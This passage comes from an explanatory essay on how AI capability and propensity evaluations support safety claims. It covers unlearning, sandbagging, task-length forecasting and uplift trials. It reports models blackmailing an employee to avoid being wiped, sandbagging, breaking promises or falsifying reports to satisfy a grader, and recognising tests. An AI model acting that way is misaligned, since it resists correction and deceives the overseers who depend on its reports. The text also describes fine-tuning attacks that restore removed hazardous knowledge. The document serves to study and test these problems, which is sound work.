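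The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The most successful unlearning method reduced accuracy to 26%. The best of the five input attacks raised accuracy only to 28%, so a red team limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack, however, raised accuracy to 66%.

Fine-tuning attacks were the most effective. None took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight unlearning methods a single step restored more than 25 points. One step can hardly teach a model biology, so the knowledge was presumably still in the weights. Only one unlearning method resisted the attacks well, limiting the model to 36% under the strongest attack, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

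Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could give an upper bound on what people might achieve with prompts alone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These results support treating a fine-tuned score as a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. But this is only an observed pattern with exceptions, the models all came from a single family, and somebody may yet invent a prompt attack that does better.

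*TamperBench* (2026) makes such tests easier to repeat by collecting tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much of its general ability survives. The second measurement matters because a model that has lost much of its general ability, like the one that barely wrote fluently, can look safe.

### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Researchers deliberately made the locked models underperform. Whether the results carry over to a model that came to underperform on its own depends on how much the cause of the underperformance matters. Redwood Research argues that the cause should not matter much for fine-tuning, because training rewards better performance whatever made the model underperform. Evidence that fine-tuning works on models that underperform for many different reasons would support this argument.

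Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models that had the password lock from the start, instead of acquiring it afterwards. Fine-tuning still unlocked them, but it took two to four times as much data as for models locked later. This weakens the suspicion that fine-tuning works only by undoing superficial changes from later training, although the models were tiny and the task was an artificial one with short strings of digits.

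Internal methods seem to depend much more on what caused the underperformance. Le and colleagues found that a direction learned from grade-school science questions could recover knowledge of hazardous biology if both models had learned to underperform in the same way. But a direction taken from a model that was told to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model that was trained to. A tester who doesn't know why a natural model is underperforming would not know which direction to use. The tester would also need examples of the model answering honestly, which may not be available.

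Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why planted cases may be too easy. A password is a simple condition, and a natural model might hold back for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models were also trained intensively on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. And because the models imitated a weak model's attempts at the task, they sometimes succeeded by accident, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

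Taylor and colleagues think a natural sandbagger could be either harder or easier to catch than Cedar. It might adapt to testers' attempts to elicit its abilities. But it might also have to reason in writing about when and how to fail, and testers could read that reasoning. Cedar produced no such reasoning because it had learned to imitate a weaker model directly.

There are few natural cases of models underperforming to use for comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This behavior was unintended, but it is very different from a model deliberately failing a test of its ability to build weapons.

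Experiments that plant abilities in a model also have a limit, which Redwood Research calls the problem of an inaccessible ceiling. To measure how much of an ability a method recovers, researchers must already have a way to make the model show all of it. In these experiments, they use the password. If no known prompt, password or training could bring out an ability, researchers could not measure how much of it elicitation had missed.

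## From test tasks to harder and real-world tasks

If elicitation has worked, a developer knows how well a model can do on a set of test tasks. The safety claim is about other tasks, most of which are longer, harder or too dangerous to run. To predict how the model would do on those, the developer has to know what made the test tasks hard for it and how much more of that difficulty the real tasks contain.

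A model's average test score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, and it gives the same forecast for an easy new question as for a hard one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. If testers had included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the average would have dropped below 40%, although the model's knowledge would have been the same.

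A test can also measure the wrong thing. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, nearly half of which set out to measure something with a contested or missing definition. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on textbook biology. A good score doesn't obviously show that a model could coach somebody through making a pathogen in a laboratory. The essay still defends using such tests to rule out dangers, since a model that lacks the knowledge even after thorough attempts to elicit it is less likely to be dangerous.

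That inference works only if the dangerous task also demands everything the proxy task does. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that meets a task's demands in three areas but will probably fail because the task demands level 4 in a fourth area, where the system has only level 2. If that demand comes from the test itself, such as a strict rule about how to format the answer, the failure is weak evidence that the system would fail at a real attack that has no such rule.

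### Theories of capability

Evaluators need some theory of how a capability produces scores, and Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that they seldom say which one they are using. Most rely on classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score $\phi$ as the sum of a true score $\theta$ and a random error $\varepsilon$:

$$\phi = \theta + \varepsilon$$

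The error is zero on average and unrelated to the true score. In practice, the evaluator estimates $\theta$ as the share of correct answers, so every question counts equally.

Item response theory, which underlies many standardised tests for people, is the source of the capability formula given earlier. Jo and Wilson write it in a slightly different form, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each question $i$:

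$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i)$$

As before, $b_i$ stands for difficulty. The other value, $a_i$, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Classical test theory and item response theory can give different ability estimates for the same answers. Suppose two models take a test of four equally difficult questions ($b = 0$). Two of the questions discriminate poorly ($a = 0.5$) and two discriminate well ($a = 2$). The first model gets only the poor discriminators right, and the second gets only the good ones right. Both score 50%, so classical test theory gives them the same ability. Under item response theory, the best-fitting ability is about −0.86 for the first model and +0.86 for the second. On another question with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, the first model would have a 15% chance of success and the second an 85% chance.

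Jo and Wilson found a similar disagreement when they tested seven small open models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on the word-category and sarcasm tasks, but its ability estimated with item response theory was lower on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

A third family, cognitive diagnostic models, replaces the single ability with a list of separate skills. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. In the strictest version, a test-taker who has every required skill succeeds with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks any of them succeeds with probability $g$, the chance of a lucky guess.

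Whether we assume one general ability or several separate skills makes a large difference to what a clean result means. Suppose that breaking into a network takes three skills and a model has two of them. It will fail nearly every exercise, so if we assumed a single ability, we would place it far below the level required. But if the skills are separate, a user who supplies the third could succeed with the model's help almost every time.

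Evaluators can also account for the way some skills depend on others. When Jo and Wilson did this, they could attribute some of the models' mistakes to a lack of world knowledge. Their estimates of several models' social reasoning therefore rose markedly, even though the answers were the same.

All these theories assume that whatever they don't explain is random noise. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is reasonable for people but false for AI systems, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the software settings and the rest of the conversation. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, all written by the same team or program. If a model does badly with that style of wording, adding more questions in the same style will not average out the effect.

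### Where the difficulty numbers come from

Item response theory requires a difficulty for each question, which evaluators normally estimate from the results of many models. Voudouris and colleagues warn that this is circular, since a high difficulty then means only that many models failed the question. The estimates also depend on which models took part, so a model's measured ability can change when testers add stronger models. The most serious problem for a safety claim is that nobody can assign a difficulty to a task that no model has attempted, and dangerous tasks usually haven't been attempted.

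The method works well for other purposes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Voudouris also co-authored, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's ability, and the method could detect simple forms of sandbagging. Predicting the rest of a benchmark from part of it is much easier than predicting performance on a task outside every benchmark.

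Psychologists who study memory can avoid this circularity by measuring difficulty independently, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Theories of memory predict, for example, that people will find a list harder to recall if the distracting items shown between study and recall are the list's own items in a different order. AI testers could measure a model's performance curve on harmless tasks that share their demands with a dangerous one, then extend the curve to the dangerous task. Engineers similarly estimate a material's strength without loading it to catastrophic failure. Voudouris and colleagues think the main scientific problem is finding demands that the harmless and dangerous tasks really share.

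### Three curves through the same points

Even with the right demand, testers have to choose a shape for the curve. Suppose that the demand is the number of steps, $k$, and that a model completes each step with probability 0.9. It has to complete all of them, so its success rate is $0.9^k$. The testers don't know this rule. They run tasks of two and six steps often enough to learn that the success rates are 81.0% and 53.1%, and then fit a logistic curve through the two points:

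$$P(k) = \sigma(2.112 - 0.331k)$$

They could equally have used the logarithm of the number of steps, which gives $\sigma(2.285 - 1.205\ln k)$.

| Steps | $0.9^k$ | Logistic in $k$ | Logistic in $\ln k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 68.7% | 64.9% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 15 | 20.6% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 0.04% | 14.0% |

At four steps, the first logistic curve is about three points too high, and the testers would need roughly 1,800 runs to detect the error reliably. At 30 steps, it is too low by a factor of about 100. Someone who made 100 independent attempts at a 30-step attack would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once under the true rule, but only a 4% chance according to that curve. All three curves fit the short tasks almost equally well, so the forecast for 30 steps comes from the testers' theory of how steps combine.

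More runs of the short tasks would do little to fix this. About 30 runs at 15 steps would be enough to show that the first logistic curve is wrong, but the testers would need about 300 to distinguish the second curve from the true rule. They learn most about long tasks by running the longest ones they safely can.

### How real agents do on longer tasks

The testing organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, as in the last column of the table. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that an exponential curve, the continuous version of $0.9^k$, fitted METR's results about as well.

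Ord proposed that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. The agent's chance of failing would then be the same in each successive minute of work, so doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's curve gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

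The two curves diverge on longer tasks, as in the invented example. If the failure rate were constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have about a 0.09% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two published horizons, gives about 9%.

Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve and found that the failure rate seems to fall during a task. Agents would therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate suggests. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares several curves across 36 combinations of model and task type, and finds that a constant failure rate per step fits best in 28 of them. In most of the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then began to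 fail, which tests on shorter tasks would not reveal.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because the same curve can arise when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model fails 5% of the steps in one kind of task and 30% in another, and testers pool equal numbers of both. The failure rate per step appears to fall from 17.5% at the first step to about 6% at the eleventh, because by then nearly all the surviving attempts are at the easier kind. For tasks of 20 steps, the pooled success rate is 18%, but the true rates are less than 0.1% for the harder kind and 36% for the easier kind, which an attacker who is free to choose a target will look for.

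Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations, because they tend to have the same outcome if some tasks are easy for a model and others hopeless. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao's analysis contradicts a falling failure rate for five leading models in one version of the data, but it depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

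Estimates of these horizons also depend on statistical choices. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and had too little data to estimate 95% horizons with confidence. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 80% horizon is even more sensitive, and Zhao cites work in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length changed it by about a factor of ten.

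### Predictions tested on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues have tried a remedy similar to Voudouris and colleagues' on a large scale. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for scoring questions from 0 to 5 and above on one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, use the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and this figure would stay the same if testers added more hard questions.

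One of the 18 scales measures volume, the time a competent person needs for the task. Ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, are harder than one addition, although each addition is no harder by itself. A tester who ignored volume would underestimate how well the model can add.

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. On the ranking measure described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5, the program scored 0.84 on questions like those in its training data, 0.81 on new types of task and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Two other predictors that used the text of the questions lost more accuracy on new material. On new benchmarks, the program's accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

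These results concern new subject matter more than greater difficulty, because the researchers held out whole benchmarks rather than the hardest questions. They also had few questions that the best models usually failed, so to draw each ability curve they added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. Some assumption about untested tasks is probably unavoidable when a model still succeeds at the top of the scale, but the estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on it.

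*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests more directly whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it will do on hard ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so scores no longer distinguish between them.

1. For each half-year, the researchers took the three strongest models from the previous half-year and set aside the problems that all three had solved.
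2. They collected a newer model's correct solutions to those easy problems.
3. Another model compared these solutions with earlier models' solutions, two at a time, and judged which showed more capability.
4. From the comparisons, the researchers predicted the newer model's ability on the remaining, harder problems, which they measured with item response theory.

Pairwise comparisons estimated the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 with an average squared error of 0.26, so the typical error was about half a unit of ability. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones had an average squared error of 1.37. Three other methods, including scoring each solution separately, did not beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Their errors grew as the gap in ability between the new and earlier models widened, but the errors of the pairwise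 comparisons did not. Pairwise comparisons also beat the baseline on coding for six closed models whose full reasoning outsiders cannot read, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

But in early 2025, the pairwise method underestimated the mathematical ability of a new kind of model, the first reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error for these models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released at the same time. On a question with a discrimination of 1, underestimating ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units means that a model with a predicted 50% chance of success really has an 89% to 95% chance. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge removed only about half of the error. For a safety claim, underestimating ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the testers could not have foreseen this error from the earlier models' results.

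### From model scores to what people can do

To make claims about misuse, the developer also has to infer what a person can do with a model from what the model can do alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people could do with AI models in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

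The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were themselves proxies, since the participants made a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

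The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The trial was large, but too few people succeeded for it to provide much evidence about this outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

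Other results suggest that AI may have a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more participants had succeeded.

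Hong and colleagues had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks, including the virology test on which GPT-5.6 Sol later beat human virologists. Good benchmark answers evidently did not lead to much success in the lab. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

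These results don't settle what people could do with current models. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and developers have released several generations of models since. The models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for the assembly task, and a newer model that gets these right could remove that obstacle at once. People also get better at using the tools with practice, whereas the participants started with four hours of general training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

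A large enough trial costs millions of dollars, but Vaccaro and colleagues' plan to forecast new models' uplift from benchmark scores works only if the scores correlate with trial results. SecureBio proposes looking for such scores, which it calls "correlates of uplift". Vaccine researchers similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate protection from disease. Trial records show where participants got stuck and whether a model's advice caused the problem. Testers could turn those sticking points into benchmark questions for each new model.

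A new model's answers to these questions are more informative than a general biology score, but correct answers don't show that the participants would have finished. Someone who has the right materials may still contaminate the cells. To learn how well the questions predict success with a new model, researchers would seem to need another trial with that model, which they were trying to avoid.

### The extrapolator's circle

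The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate from a model system because they can't study the target fully, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. One of Steel's examples is testing on rats whether a substance causes cancer in humans. To know that the result applies to humans, researchers have to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew how the substance acts in humans, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

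One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel finds this unsatisfactory because the less people know about the target, the fewer reasons they have to doubt that results carry over. A developer who has never studied real break-ins would then have more justification for extrapolating from simulated ones than a developer who has.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the model system, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If any difference at an early stage would also have to show up at a later one, they need to check only the later one. This avoids the circle because partial knowledge of the target can justify a conclusion about the whole chain.

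His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice, and nobody could ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised it very effectively while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better model for humans. Human cells in a dish also accumulated more of one kind of DNA damage than rats did, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound for humans. Trott notes that a sceptic could object to comparing cells in a dish with cells in a living animal.

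Testers could divide a cyberattack in the same way, into finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, moving through the network and taking the data. They can't test a model on a network without the owner's permission, but a company can allow a test of one stage on its own systems. If the model finds weaknesses in real software about as often as in the exercises, it is less likely that the two differ in an important way at that stage. If it does far better on the real software, the exercises were too hard at that stage, and failing them is poor evidence of safety.

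The comparison is only as good as the list of stages, because testers who trace one route into a network learn nothing about another, such as phoning the help desk for a password. Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. He describes an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Nearly everybody gained at first, but then landowners found that rented machines made it easier to harvest twice in quick succession, and labourers earned less. Releasing a model could similarly change its surroundings, as users share methods and build tools that did not exist when the testers made their comparison.

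## Predicting how a model will choose to act

If a developer can show that a model is unable to carry out a serious attack, the model's inclinations don't matter. Once a model can carry one out, as OpenAI concluded about Astra, the developer has to argue that the model would not attack anyone in the situations it will encounter. This is a propensity claim, which concerns how the model responds to incentives and cues, and most methods for supporting capability claims work poorly for it.

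Capability testers try to get the highest score they can, and each improvement brings them closer to the maximum they want to bound. A propensity has no such maximum. A tester who pushes harder for bad behaviour, by adding a threat, a deadline or a more tempting opportunity, changes the model's incentives and so measures its behaviour in a different situation. Voudouris and colleagues make this criticism of red-teaming, arguing that it samples only a tiny region of possible situations, chosen for their hostility. It therefore can't distinguish behaviour that appears only under contrived provocation from behaviour that would appear reliably across many situations.

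How a model chooses to act also depends on what situation it thinks it is in. While a long sum is equally hard in a test and in a real office, a chance to cheat offers different incentives in what looks like an honesty test than in a real office, at least to a model that can tell the two apart.

### Three claims from one transcript

Suppose a tester publishes a transcript in which an AI agent threatens an employee. The transcript might support the claim that this can happen, meaning that there is at least one input to which the model responds with a threat. One transcript is enough for that if other people can reproduce it. A reader might also conclude that the model makes threats at a certain rate in this scenario, which takes many runs to establish. Or the reader might conclude that the model would threaten people in ordinary use. For that, somebody also has to know how often ordinary use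 presents the model with situations like this one. If $c$ stands for a kind of situation, then

$$P(\text{threat in ordinary use}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{threat} \mid c)$$

An experiment estimates $P(\text{threat} \mid c)$ for one or a few kinds of situation. It usually provides no information about $P(c)$, how often such a situation arises, which can matter more. For example, suppose a model blackmails someone in 65% of runs of a scenario that arises once in ten million tasks. Suppose it also falsifies a log in 0.1% of the coding tasks where a program fails its checks, which make up a tenth of all its tasks. It would then falsify logs more than a thousand times as often as it blackmails anyone, although a transcript of the blackmail would get far more attention.

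Showing that a behavior can happen is still worthwhile. A single reproduced case refutes a developer's claim that a model would never do it, and a model with a billion users will be used in some very unusual situations.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic published a case study on what it called agentic misalignment, which put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas as agents with some freedom to act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the models' reasoning from one version. The model's goal is to serve American interests, and its job is to read and answer a company's emails. It learns from them that the company's leadership has approved a plan to wipe it, and that Kyle, who is responsible for the wipe, is having an affair.

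Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe, though nobody had told them to blackmail anyone. One wrote that using the information "could be considered blackmail" but that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve its goal.

The rates depended on the model and the scenario. In Kutasov and colleagues' later experiments, one model blackmailed Kyle in 65% of runs before they gave it extra training. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over the blackmail scenario and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. These results support claims about what can happen and how often it happens in these scenarios. They do not include an estimate of how often an agent in a real company would have access to an inbox like Kyle's and face the same pressure.

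### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of the research on scheming repeats the mistakes of an earlier field. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected impressive examples like this without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and that Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a repeated request for an orange.

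Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They object that the blackmail experiment's scenario was built to produce blackmail. The experimenters acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Without a less contrived scenario for comparison, we don't know whether the model would have done anything similar in other situations.

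They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model's instructions conflict. If a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better and wavers between them, nobody will worry. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting itself down may be doing the same thing, and may look sinister because of the story around the choice. An experimenter could test this by running both versions and comparing the rates.

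They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". Models can play many roles, as actors can, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is no more likely to shoot anyone afterwards.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that anecdotes are good enough for people who worry about the worst case. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern over many serves would show which. They also anticipate the reply that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whatever its propensities. They agree that such a model poses some risk but think it is of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is less reassuring when the person giving the instructions wants to cause harm.

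Anthropic later accepted part of the criticism when it explained the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the company's training had rewarded such behaviour, directly or by accident, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. On an unfamiliar agent task, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

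The model may well have been playing a part, as the critics suspected. But actors know they are acting. An agent that mistakes a real inbox for a story could still send the threat, which would harm Kyle just as much. The comparison with actors is reassuring only if models can tell fiction from reality and behave better in reality.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some newer studies have the controls that the critics asked for. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of its scenarios separately, and it distinguishes agents' tendency to scheme unprompted from their ability to scheme successfully with guidance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about the process that scores its work.

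Their hypothesis concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the model's attempts. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developer wants, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which they call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

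Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to introduce the belief that the grader and the developer disagree, because models can recognise a disagreement stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The documents described these preferences but never how AI models respond to them.
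2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents in which the preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

Both preferences have to appear in the documents. In early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to infer that everyone else wanted it too. Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader favours it and the developer opposes it, and $R_2$ the rate when their preferences are swapped. The effect is the difference between the two in log-odds:

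$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed comparatively little. This comparison is a useful control because, if the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, the effect should have grown for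 every pair.

They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding assignment only by breaking the promise. The table gives the rate of broken promises, from about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
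| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The documents did not create the dishonesty behind the 87% figure, since the late checkpoint broke its promise about that often before it had seen any of them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A model like this one might therefore keep its promises in a test only because the test seemed to be scoring honesty. The result would then be poor evidence of how the model would act in a job where only finishing the work seemed to count.

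The study covers a single training run of one model family, and mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also had to revise the documents and training many times to get reliable results. If the method found no reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model, it would be hard to tell whether the finding was true or the model had not adopted the intended beliefs.

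### Training on cases like the test

A developer who finds a harmful propensity will normally try to train it away, which can invalidate the test that revealed it. Kutasov and colleagues generated many scenarios similar to the blackmail test, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option.

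This lowered the rate of harmful choices on the three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included good ethical reasoning for the decision, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations.

Another dataset, less than a twenty-fifth of the size, produced a model that did as well on the test and better on the audits. In the dataset's conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Two models can therefore both score about 1% on the blackmail test and related tests but behave differently elsewhere, so a reader of the score needs to know what each model was trained on.

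Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on such scenarios. Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out other scenarios in which it would act harmfully.

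### How often models recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never trained on similar cases. Researchers can measure this recognition with several methods, which capture different things.

One way to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Summerfield and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Needham and others in which leading models did this well. They point out that classifying a transcript is different from recognising one's own situation. For example, a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without having any information about where its own computer is.

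A model's remark that it might be in a test is more telling when no one has asked. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made such a remark in 1% or 2% of cases. Hobbhahn also reports that the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint of OpenAI's capabilities training to 20.6% at a late one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 also often identified the purpose of a test.

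Højmark and colleagues later used the same two checkpoints for the promise-breaking task. Over that training run, the model mentioned tests more often, and its honesty depended more on what it thought the grader wanted. The two changes may have a common cause, but a single training run isn't enough to establish that.

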